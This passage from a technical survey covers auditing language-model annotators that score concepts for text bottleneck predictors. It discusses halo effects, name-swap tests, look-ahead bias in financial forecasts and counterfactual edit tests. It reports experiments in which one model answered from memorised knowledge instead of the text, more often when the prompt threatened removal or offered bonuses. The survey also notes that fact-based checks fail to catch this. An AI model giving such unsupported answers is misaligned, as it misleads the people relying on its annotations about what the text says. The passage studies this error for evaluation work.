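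Many individual scores changed even though the averages were similar. Luna's verdict differed between the two arrangements in 24% of cases, whereas repeating the same whole-rubric request on a sample changed only 14% of verdicts. On the learners' essays, using the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13% to 31% but lowered it on cohesion from 45% to 33%. This may be because joint scoring drew the levels of the different traits together, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it.

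Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that models did worse with separate calls when they also had to explain their answers. Twelve models compared pairs of chatbot responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Without explanations, separate calls lowered the average macro-F1 (the mean F1 across the possible answers) by only 0.2 points. With explanations, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and every model did worse.

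The human labels may also contain halo, so these accuracy results do not contradict the halo result. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, one person labelled each pair on all five criteria. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, human ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. A model whose scores all reflect an overall impression could match such labels better than one that scores each criterion independently.

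A bottleneck's scores serve as an explanation, so the case for scoring concepts in separate calls is stronger than the accuracy figures alone would suggest. The extra cost can also be moderate. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests for separate scoring but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the models wrote much of their output criterion by criterion even when scoring all the criteria together.

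### Older evidence and newer models

Advice to score criteria separately rests partly on tests of older models. Rao and Callison-Burch support it by citing *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) and *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched human scores for a different criterion better than human scores for the same one. Its scores for the four criteria were also mostly more alike than the human scores were, and its written explanations included remarks about the wrong criteria. Hu and colleagues reported similar confusion in GPT-4.

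*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated scores, to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single factor, and the published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. Safety and conciseness were largely separate. The analysis did not correct for the quality of the responses, so the correlation between correctness and style could be partly real.

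Newer evidence is more favourable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models separated four criteria of summary quality about as sharply as experts did and far more sharply than crowd workers. The models grouped the criteria differently from the experts, so some of their scores may still measure something different from the experts' scores.

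The severe confusion in GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to current models, but newer versions do not always show less halo. In Sunkavalli's audit, halo fell from 0.38 in Llama 3.3 to 0.16 in Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 in Amazon Nova Lite to 0.49 in Nova 2 Lite.

### Testing a bottleneck for halo

None of these experiments scored concepts for a bottleneck, so they cannot show how much halo a prediction layer would pick up or how closely that halo would follow a task label. The criteria for essays and chatbot responses all describe merit, as do food and service, so a good general impression can easily raise their scores. A concept such as "mentions a final score" is neither good nor bad, so halo probably affects it less.

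An auditor can adapt the earlier test for label information, which uses reviews that do not mention a concept, by choosing reviews that mention neither of two concepts. Suppose people find 200 reviews that mention neither service nor noise, but the annotator model records +1 for service in 40 of them and +1 for quietness in 40. If the two errors were independent, they would coincide in about 8 reviews. If they coincide in 24, their correlation is 0.5. Real links between good service and quiet rooms cannot explain this correlation, because the reviews describe neither. Different people should check the two concepts, so that one reader's overall impression does not affect both human scores. Running the test with both concepts scored in one call, and again with a separate call for each, would show how much of the halo comes from scoring them together.

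## Knowledge from outside the text in concept scores

An annotator model can use information that appears nowhere in the text, because during training it learned about many of the people, firms and events that texts name. If a review names a famous chef but doesn't describe the food, the model may still be able to infer what the food was like from what it learned about the chef. A memory shortcut is an annotation that comes from such knowledge and that the text does not support. It differs from halo, in which one part of a text affects the score for another part.

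### Support by the text and truth about the world

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song distinguish whether the text supports an annotation from whether the annotation is true of the person named. The examples below use the singer Sheryl Crow and a codebook that requires the occupation stated or implied in the text. The sentence about long walks comes from their experiment, and the other two are invented.

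| Text | Recorded occupation | Supported by the text | True of the singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sheryl Crow sings for a living" | Entertainment | Yes | Yes |
| "Sheryl Crow is a plumber in Winnipeg" | Manual trade | Yes | No |
| "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" | Entertainment | No | Yes |
| The same sentence about long walks | Politics | No | No |

"Manual trade" is a faithful score even though the text is either mistaken or about another woman with the same name. In the last two rows, the faithful answer is that the text doesn't say. "Entertainment" is a memory shortcut, and "politics" is an invention.

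Readers need some outside knowledge to understand any text, such as the fact that a Michelin star is an honour, so the boundary between the text and outside knowledge isn't always sharp. When the text is about a famous person, a simple test is to replace the name with an unknown one and leave the rest unchanged. If the score changes, the model has used information about the person from outside the text.

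### An experiment with 995 famous names

Wang and Song ran this test on 995 public figures whose biographies are among the most viewed on English Wikipedia. They matched each figure with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a small spelling change, and an unrelated synthetic name matched on region and gender. Every name in a group appeared in the same short texts. Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous person, either outright or through hints such as a birth year, while others left out occupation, age and country.

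In October 2026, three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each received 121,594 different prompts. The annotation prompt instructed the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and every question offered "cannot determine" as an answer. In a separate test, the models recognised between 93% and 99% of the public figures, so in nearly every case they had the knowledge needed to answer from memory instead of from the text.

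When the text contradicted what the models remembered about a famous person, no model chose the remembered label. When the text gave no information, Claude and Gemini never supplied a remembered occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna did so more often for famous names than for synthetic ones, by 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age and 6.8 for country. Names that shared only a first name or a surname with the famous person did not have this effect.

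GPT-5.6 Luna used its memory most for people who had been in the public eye continuously. For occupation, the difference was 30.7 points for these people and 7.3 points for people whose page views came mainly from a single month.

These results matter for bottlenecks because most texts don't mention most concepts. A developer who tested an annotator only on texts that contradict its knowledge would find no problem, even though most of the scores reaching the prediction layer would be for texts that don't mention the concept being scored. But the test texts were only a sentence or two long and the names were exceptionally famous, so the rates in ordinary documents could be quite different.

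### Incentives in the prompt

Wang and Song also added single sentences to the prompt: a warning that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project", an offer of a bonus for every specific answer, and a request for speed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered label for a famous name than for a synthetic one when the text gave no information.

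| Addition to the prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Inaccurate annotators are removed | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for specific answers | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The threat backfired, perhaps because it did not define accuracy. An answer from memory is usually accurate about the famous person, so demanding accuracy can lead the model to give that answer instead of "cannot determine". A prompt that defines accuracy as agreement with the text might avoid this, but the experiment did not test one.

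### Famous names and ratings of merit

Outside knowledge can also affect concepts that require judgement. Wang and Song had the models rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a short note. When the note described only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points from a baseline of 1.08, and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.22 from 4.70. The Gemini result held up on the 70% of names the researchers had set aside for confirmation, but the GPT result was not statistically significant on those names. Claude gave almost everyone a 5.

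Gemini had never filled in an occupation from memory, so an annotator that passes a test on factual concepts can still fail on evaluative ones. Even an irrelevant mention of the celebrity affected GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership rating. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met the celebrity at an airport raised the rating by 0.19 points when the note contained little information and lowered it by 0.25 when the note was more detailed.

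Camuffo and colleagues found a larger effect from endorsements in their study of business models. They added a sentence saying that the investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi, one of the researchers, backed one of the two models. Either famous name moved the answers about 13 percentage points further towards the endorsed model than Kazemi's name did, again on a single pair of descriptions.

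The researchers call this a halo effect, but whether it is an error depends on the concept. If the concept is likelihood of success, a rich and well-connected backer is relevant evidence, and the text mentions the backer. If the concept is the quality of the business model itself, the endorsement should make no difference. The airport meeting is a clearer case of error, since it is hardly evidence of leadership.

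### Why checks against facts miss the error

In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 specific answers about famous people's occupations, ages and countries that the text did not support. Of these, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person. An auditor who checked the answers against a reference work would conclude that the model was almost perfect, and a stricter check with better records would only strengthen that conclusion.

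Human annotators may miss the error for the same reason. Someone who recognises Sheryl Crow may write "singer" without noticing that the text never says so, and the same answer from the model then counts as agreement. Asking annotators to mark the phrases that support their answers would reduce this risk, and replacing the names before they read the texts would remove most of it.

Random samples also contain few relevant cases. Suppose 2% of the texts in a corpus name a famous person without giving an occupation. A sample of 360 texts would include about seven of them. With a shortcut rate of 17%, only about one of the seven would have a wrong score. An auditor should therefore search for such texts or write some.

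Comparing two annotator models could help in this case, because Claude and Gemini had learned the same facts but did not use them. It would not help if both models filled gaps in the text with memorized facts.

### The namesake reminder and name masking

Wang and Song tested two safeguards. In the first, a namesake reminder, they told the model that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. In the second, name masking, they replaced the name with a neutral placeholder. Both reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcuts for occupation, age and country to zero, and accuracy on these concepts stayed at 99% or more when the text did state them.

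The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts that indicated gender through pronouns, partly because the model declined to answer more often. Masking names raised accuracy on the same texts to 100%, but it would remove the evidence from any text where only the name indicates gender. It also requires software that finds every name, and it is unsuitable when the concept concerns who the person is.

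The reminder has another drawback outside the experiment. Most texts that name Sheryl Crow are about the singer, so telling the model otherwise would usually be false and could make it misread the text. Instructing the model to ignore what it knows about the person would be more honest, but the study did not test whether this works equally well.

A developer can also score each text with and without names and inspect the differences. This check flagged 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's annotations, and replacing them with the ones made without names raised the model's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. The check needs two calls per text, so a developer who can't afford to run it on the whole corpus may still be able to run it on a sample.

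### Look-ahead bias in finance

A more serious problem arises when the model has memorized the outcome that the pipeline is meant to predict. Researchers in finance often have a language model score old news or company statements, then test whether the scores predict what happened next. If the model's training data includes later reports, its scores may reflect the outcome, a problem economists call look-ahead bias.

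Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened later. Names, dates and reported figures would usually stay the same, but judgements of sentiment, risk or importance might change, and many useful bottleneck concepts are judgements of this kind. For example, a 2007 article about the housing market might have seemed optimistic at the time, but a model that has read about the 2008 crash may score it as negative.

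The bias is sometimes visible in the answers. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) describes an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which Llama 2 had to predict risks from company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than 25% of cases. The same knowledge could affect a numerical risk score without being visible in it.

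In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) studied a pipeline that resembles a bottleneck with one concept. Llama-3.3-70B scored 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's share price, and a linear regression related the scores to the next day's return. To measure memory, the researchers gave the model only the company's name and the date and asked whether the price had gone up or down, or whether this was unknown. They used the combined probability of "up" and "down" to measure how readily the model gave an answer, correct or not, instead of "unknown".

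Kodak's shares rose sharply on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan. Given only the company's name and that date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across the sample, on days when the model's output indicated recall, the direction it gave predicted actual returns, so its recall was informative.

The headline scores also predicted returns better on those days. A one-step increase in the score went with a 0.303% higher return when the model was certain it remembered the outcome, and 0.141% when it recalled nothing. This suggests that memory affected the scores, but the difference could also arise because the days a model remembers tend to be days with dramatic news, when prices may move further in response to any headline.

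Gao and colleagues point out that the difference was no longer significant for headlines from 2024, after the model's training data ended. This is weak support, because the model recalled almost nothing about 2024, which left hardly any variation in memory to test. The headline scores still predicted returns in 2024, so memory cannot explain all of their earlier success.

*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a more direct comparison using twelve small models whose training data ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Models whose data covered the outcome period had a predictive advantage of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation.

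### When remembered knowledge becomes task leakage

Any score that depends on outside knowledge is unfaithful, but it causes task leakage, I(S; Y | C) > 0, only if that knowledge adds information about the label beyond the true concept. In a bottleneck that predicts star ratings, a memorized fact about a chef's age may produce a wrong score that carries almost no information about the label. But if the model gives +1 for service because it has memorized the restaurant's good reputation, that score helps predict the stars even though the model had no access to this reviewer's rating.

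Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model remembers the outcome itself, with the formula

score = μ(X) + γLε.

Here μ(X) is the best forecast from the text, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from it. L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how strongly that memory affects the score. Both run from 0 to 1, and there is no leakage if either is 0. If L = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the score includes 40% of ε. If a share price then rises ten percentage points more than the best forecast from the headline, the score is four points higher than that forecast. The average squared error falls to (1 − 0.4)² = 36% of what it would be without leakage.

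The advantage a model gets from memorized outcomes disappears when the pipeline scores new events. Testing on a random held-out part of an old dataset would not reveal this loss, since the model may have memorized outcomes in both parts. Ludwig and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model with fixed weights on texts published after its release. Confidential documents can also work if they never entered the training data.

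Outside knowledge can also make predictions worse. In an early test, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin replaced the company names in headlines. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, the masked headlines predicted returns better than the originals, even for dates covered by the training data. General knowledge of the company had apparently interfered with how the model scored the news. The scores for the original headlines were less faithful to the text, but their lower accuracy gave no sign of task leakage.

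### Instructions and masking in financial texts

Telling a model to ignore later events does not seem to work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training data. It was right only 40% of the time for quarters after its training data ended.

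Masking is also less reliable for long documents than for short texts about hobbies, because a long document contains many other clues. GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen even after the researchers had masked the names, numbers, places and dates. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all of their masked calls. A failed attempt to identify a company doesn't prove that masking worked, since a different prompt might succeed.

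*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when texts are masked. GPT-4o-mini scored 2,488 earnings calls on ten named credit-risk factors, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quoted a passage to support each score. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised whether the rating agency S&P later downgraded the company. When the average of the ten scores was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a downgrade was 4.5 points higher for the original texts and 3.5 points higher for the masked ones.

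Masking also changed the evidence for the scores, and for competitive position only about a third of the original scores kept the same supporting passage. Even when the passage stayed the same, the score often changed, usually towards greater risk. The researchers give the example of a layoff of 10,000 people, which may signal collapse at a struggling retailer but discipline at a profitable technology firm.

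Wu and colleagues describe the weaker predictions as a loss of genuine information. For a bottleneck, part of that information may be a problem because it comes from outside the text. If the original score reflects that the retailer is struggling, and the call doesn't say so, the score is more useful but less faithful. The numbers in a call are part of the text, so a faithful score can use them.

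The researchers also masked everything except one type of detail and had the model estimate the downgrade risk directly. For each one-standard-deviation rise in this estimate, the probability of a downgrade was 6.1 points higher for the original texts, 4.7 points higher with everything masked, and 5.8 points higher with only numbers and dates left in. A developer could therefore mask names and keep the figures with little loss of predictive power. But when the same software masked the numbers too, GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.9% of the companies. A more thorough method that also paraphrased the text reduced this to 9.0%, but its scores predicted downgrades about as poorly as those from the fully masked texts.

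## Counterfactual text edits as tests of concept scores

Swapping a famous name for an unknown one is one case of a more general test, in which an auditor edits one part of a text and scores both versions. A faithful concept score changes if the edit changes what the text says about the concept, and otherwise stays the same. Good food and good service often go together in real reviews, which complicates audits based on correlations. An edit can change what a review says about the food without changing what it says about the service.

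Suppose the annotator model scores this review for service: "The soup was delicious. The waiter ignored us for half an hour. We had a table near the window." The faithful score is −1.

| Edit | New wording | Faithful service score |
|---|---|---|
| Target edit | "The waiter looked after us all evening." | +1 |
| Target edit by removal | No sentence about the waiter | 0 |
| Nuisance edit | "The soup was cold and salty." | −1 |
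| Placebo edit | "We had a table by the window." | −1 |

A target edit changes only the scored concept, such as service in a restaurant review. A nuisance edit changes only a different attribute, such as food, and a placebo edit changes neither. Auditors need placebo edits because some annotators change their answers after any rewording, or even between two calls on the same text. If the service score changes as often after adding "by the window" as after changing the soup to cold, the annotator is unstable, but the changes don't show that it confuses food with service.

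An annotator that always answers −1 passes every nuisance and placebo edit, and one that changes its answer whenever the text changes passes every target edit that requires a change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that how often a judge correctly keeps its verdict puts no limit on how often it correctly changes it, so an auditor has to report both rates.

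### Measuring the size of a change

A change of 0.3 in a score is large on some scales and trivial on others. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein therefore divides the change by the gap between the concept's two classes. For service, the gap Δ is the average score of reviews with good service minus the average score of reviews with bad service, in a set of reviews where food and service are unrelated. Nuisance sensitivity is then

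(1/n) Σ dᵢ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)] / Δ,

where xᵢ is a text, xᵢ′ is the same text after a nuisance edit, s is the score and n is the number of edited texts. The sign dᵢ is +1 if the edit improves the food and −1 if it makes the food worse, since good food usually accompanies good service.

Suppose service scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.8 for good service and 0.2 for bad, a gap of 0.6. If improving only the food raises the service score by 0.3 on average, nuisance sensitivity is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, meaning the food edit moves the service score half as far as a change from bad to good service would.

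Changes in opposite directions cancel in this average. If the score rises by 0.3 on half of the reviews and falls by 0.3 on the rest, the signed measure is 0, although every score changed. Klein therefore also averages the absolute changes, which gives 0.3 here. Applying the signed formula to target edits gives target sensitivity, which should be close to 1.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

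A short proof shows that a score can separate good service from bad perfectly and still depend on the food. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad, and let the score be

s = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

| Service (T) | Food (N) | Score | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (0) | Bad (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bad (0) | Good (1) | α | 0.5 |
| Good (1) | Bad (0) | 1 | 1 |
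| Good (1) | Good (1) | 1 + α | 1.5 |

Every review with good service scores at least 1, and every review with bad service scores at most α, which is less than 1. The score therefore ranks every good case above every bad one, so its AUROC, the probability that a random good case outranks a random bad one, is 1. When food and service are unrelated, the gap between the classes is also 1, so nuisance sensitivity equals α. This sensitivity could be 0.01 or 0.99 without changing the AUROC.

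The proof requires graded scores. A yes/no score that is always right equals the concept, so it cannot also depend on the food. A yes/no score that makes mistakes can. Suppose an annotator uses its verdict on the food as the service score in 30% of reviews and reads the service correctly in the rest. If food and service agree in 80% of reviews, the score is right 94% of the time. If food and service are unrelated, it is right 85% of the time, the gap is 0.7, and nuisance sensitivity is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43.

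An annotator that makes random errors on 15% of all calls has the same gap of 0.7 but a signed nuisance sensitivity of 0. Its absolute sensitivity is 0.36, because two independent calls disagree 25.5% of the time regardless of the edit. Placebo edits would also produce 0.36 for this annotator, so the absolute measure is hard to interpret without them.

### CEBaB

The main collection of suitable text edits is *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), which is built from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowd workers received a review and a goal, such as making the description of the food negative or removing any sign of what the food was like, and had to keep everything else the same. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars.

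In a simplified example from Abraham and colleagues, the original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." One edit makes the lobster terrible, another makes the waiter friendly, and a third removes any mention of the waiter. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the label the edit was meant to produce.

These labels make CEBaB unusually useful for testing a bottleneck, because they show whether people thought an edit about the food also changed what the review said about the service. Food edits should be the best at exposing halo in the other scores, because they change the overall impression most. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service and 0.72 for noise.

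CEBaB's edits are often extensive. Their normalised edit distances, which measure how much of a text changed, peak near 0.28 and 0.77. The dataset has been public since 2022, so current annotator models may have seen its texts and labels in training. An auditor should therefore test some new reviews too.

### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivity to food

Klein used CEBaB to test probes rather than prompted annotators. The probes classified service as good or bad from the hidden states (internal activations) of one of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiment, food and service were both good or both bad in 90% of the training texts.

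The probes were very accurate, and the best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.966. Nine Qwen probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, to within 0.01. When people rewrote only the text about the food, the service scores from these equally accurate probes moved by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between the scores for bad and good service. The table gives the corresponding ranges for the other tasks.

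| What the probe scores | What the edit changes | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment in product reviews | Use of negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment in product reviews | Use of "I", "my" or "we" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

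Target edits did not distinguish the better service probes from the worse ones. Across all training conditions, the most accurate probes had target sensitivities between 0.84 and 1.19, while their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

Most of the systematic error came from the training data. When Klein trained probes on texts in which food and service were unrelated, the range for the most accurate Qwen probes fell to 0.02–0.28. The last row of the table also supports this explanation, since customers write "I" about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, but the probes learned to use it when the training sample linked it to sentiment. Some errors on individual texts remained even when the concepts were unrelated in the training data. On the restaurant reviews, the median absolute sensitivity was 0.25, while the signed figure was 0.07 and placebo edits produced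 0.06.

### What carries over to prompted annotators

The figures of 0.54 to 0.83 do not estimate how far GPT-4's service score would move, because a prompted annotator receives a written definition of service and has not been fitted to a sample where food and service agree 90% of the time. It also outputs a category, so small shifts in its internal evidence often leave the answer unchanged. But it may still infer the quality of the service from the food when a remark about the waiter is vague.

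The result applies more directly to the small networks trained to reproduce a large model's labels in systems such as C³M. These networks learn from ordinary reviews, and in CEBaB the food and service labels agree in roughly three quarters of reviews. The networks' scores are also graded, as in the proof. Even if the large model's labels are perfect, a small network can learn to use what a review says about the food to predict the service label.

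An easier check from the same experiments needs labels but no edits. Klein chose the probe that best recognised good service in reviews where food and service conflicted, instead of the most accurate probe overall. For Qwen, this lowered the average sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by only 0.012. A developer could choose between two annotation prompts in the same way. The check can't replace edits, because a score that reverses the opinion of the food would be perfect on the conflicting reviews.

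### Edit tests on prompted models

No one seems to have published a test that edits texts to check the annotator in a text bottleneck. The closest experiments test language models that judge texts against a written criterion. Hu and colleagues, who found that such evaluators confused fluency with relevance, also damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and had people check the effects. The evaluators again confused criteria.

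Chen and colleagues used text edits to test seven models that judged whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only style, clause order, length or formatting, and should not have affected the verdict. Others made the claim broader, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", or stronger, for example from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict.

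The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A conventional robustness test would have measured only the first rate. The judges noticed broader claims more often than stronger ones, by 12.1 percentage points, and all seven showed this difference. A bottleneck concept such as "expresses certainty" may therefore be riskier than "praises the service". The 31.9% rate is a poor guide to sentiment concepts, because turning a rude waiter into a friendly one is a much larger change than removing "may".

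The comparison also depends on the cut-off between verdicts. A judge that changes its verdict on slight evidence looks more sensitive but is also easier to mislead. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a graded score, chose the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges at cut-offs where at least 90% of style edits left the verdict unchanged. A bottleneck developer comparing annotators could do the same, although annotators may respond differently to a graded question than to the pipeline's usual one.

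Edits can also reveal influences that a model's explanation leaves out. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and still preferred the woman in 70% after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations never mentioned gender. The same caution applies to the snippets that GPT-4 quotes in the Text Bottleneck Model, because quoting a remark about the waiter doesn't prove that the remark determined the score.

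### Edits written by language models

Human edits are expensive, so several researchers have a language model write them. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to change one aspect of a CEBaB review and keep the others fixed. They measured how much each edit changed another model's predicted star rating, and compared this with the effect of the human edit. The average error was 0.32, where 0 is perfect. Using a random review with the desired aspect value instead of an edit gave an error of 0.66, and the best method of finding a similar existing review gave 0.52. Averaging over ten ChatGPT edits per review lowered the error to 0.29.

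Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking in *LIBERTy*. They built artificial worlds in which some attributes influence others, then had GPT-4o write interviews, medical forum posts and personal statements from the attribute values. To change an attribute, they recalculated the attributes that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again. For instance, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. Edits by another language model had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method of finding a similar text.

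Toker and colleagues attribute the difference to what the edits are compared against. People and language models both change as little as possible when they edit a short review, so their edits to CEBaB look alike. Neither kind of edit includes every change that would follow from being a different nurse.

However, a minimal edit is usually the right test of a concept score. If an edit changes only the nurse's gender, the score for "department" should stay the same, even if gender and department are strongly linked in the world. The low error on CEBaB is therefore more relevant to a bottleneck than the high error on LIBERTy, although both experiments measured how edits changed a predicted label rather than concept scores.

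LIBERTy also records the attribute values that GPT-4o had to express in each generated text, so an auditor could compare an annotator's scores with the record. The record isn't perfect; human readers found 94.2% of the intended values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the personal statements.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Language models tend to tidy a text while they edit it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this can create a false effect in the scores of a reward model, which rates how good a response is. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward.

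Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite back to the original attribute and compare the two rewritten versions. In the example, the second rewrite starts with a vowel again, has no typos and also scores −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is 0. For a service score, the comparison would be

s(food made bad, then good again) − s(food made bad),

starting from a review with good food. Both texts have passed through the rewriting model, so both should be equally tidy.

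The proof that this works assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score separately from the attribute under study. The first assumption fails if GPT-4o makes the whole review angrier when it changes the food to bad and more cheerful when it changes the food to good. The second is doubtful for scores limited to −1, 0 and +1, because tidier prose might raise a borderline score from 0 to +1 but cannot raise one that is already +1.

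Reber and colleagues applied the method to a sentiment classifier and correctly found that review length had almost no effect, even in data where long reviews were mostly positive. Producing both sets of rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60, so a bottleneck developer could afford to use the method on every concept.

### Flawed edits and flawed filters

The reliability of an edit test depends on the quality of its edits. Klein used two language models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, to check each pair of texts without labels showing which was the original. A food edit passed only if, according to both models, the food had changed, the service and all other major meaning had not, and the text was still fluent. Only 41% of 210 human-written CEBaB edits passed.

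The share of bad edits may be lower than 59%, because on a larger set with human labels, the filter rejected half of the edits that had changed the right aspect according to the workers. Some of those rejections may still be correct, since the labels do not cover fluency or other changes of meaning. The filter also rejected 84% of the edits that had missed their goal, and the share of pairs that were correct by the human labels rose from 83% before filtering to 94% after.

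A language model that filters edits may also share the annotator's faults. Qwen3-32B judged that the service had stayed the same in only 62% of the food edits, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 93%. Compared with human labels, Qwen3-32B mostly erred by reporting changes that people did not see. If a filter infers worse service from worse food, it rejects the pairs on which an annotator with the same halo effect would fail, which makes the annotator look better than it is.

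The results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. For the most accurate Qwen probes, sensitivity to food ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 on the 86 accepted ones. The filter may have removed edits that really changed the service, or edits that revealed the probes' errors. The filter hardly changed how the probes ranked by sensitivity.

Changes in the strength of an opinion are especially hard to catch. "Not good" and "bad" differ in their use of negation, but "bad" is also harsher, so a sentiment score can legitimately change. When Klein planted known errors in edits that the filter had accepted, gpt-oss-120b alone let through 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, and the two models together let through 16% to 18%. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits to be wrong. One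 edit replaced "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary", which is much fainter praise.

The editing model can also misread the text. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) found that their editing model often mixed up which answer option referred to which person. Calling the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" made the test more valid. A review that compares two waiters could cause the same confusion.

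### Nuisances that nobody named and concepts that cannot change alone

An edit test covers only the nuisances that the auditor thinks of. Some of the probes' sentiment scores depended on the word "I", which few people would suspect. Obvious nuisances to test include the other concepts in the bottleneck, length, and writing style. For task leakage, the most important nuisance is the reviewer's overall verdict. Changing "We will be back" to "We will not be back" leaves the description of the waiter intact, so any systematic change in the service score comes from the verdict.

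Some concepts cannot change without changing others. A worse meal at the same price is worse value, so if an edit lowers "Food Quality", a lower score for "Value for Money" would be correct. Matton and colleagues assume that an edit can change each concept without affecting the others, which is plausible for a candidate's age and gender but false for these two concepts.

Even a small substitution can change the meaning of a sentence. Klein tried to test toxicity scores by replacing references to Muslims or gay people in online comments with references to other groups. The filter rejected most of these edits, often because the swap altered a claim about the group, such as a statement that a baker had discriminated against a gay couple. When a concept and a nuisance variable are entangled like this, people have to score the edited text again, because the instruction given to the editor doesn't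 determine the right score.

### A protocol for a bottleneck annotator

These studies suggest a test that a developer could run on each important concept. For service, it would go as follows.

1. Choose about 200 reviews, including some that never mention the service. Write target edits to good, bad and absent service, and nuisance edits to the food and the overall verdict. Add placebo edits that change about as many words as the nuisance edits do.
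2. Replace single phrases and leave the rest of the text identical. If a language model proposes the replacements, use one from a different family than the annotator.
3. Have people score the service in both versions without knowing which is the original or what the edit was for. Other people should check whether the food or verdict changed. Keep the nuisance edits for which the human service score stayed the same.
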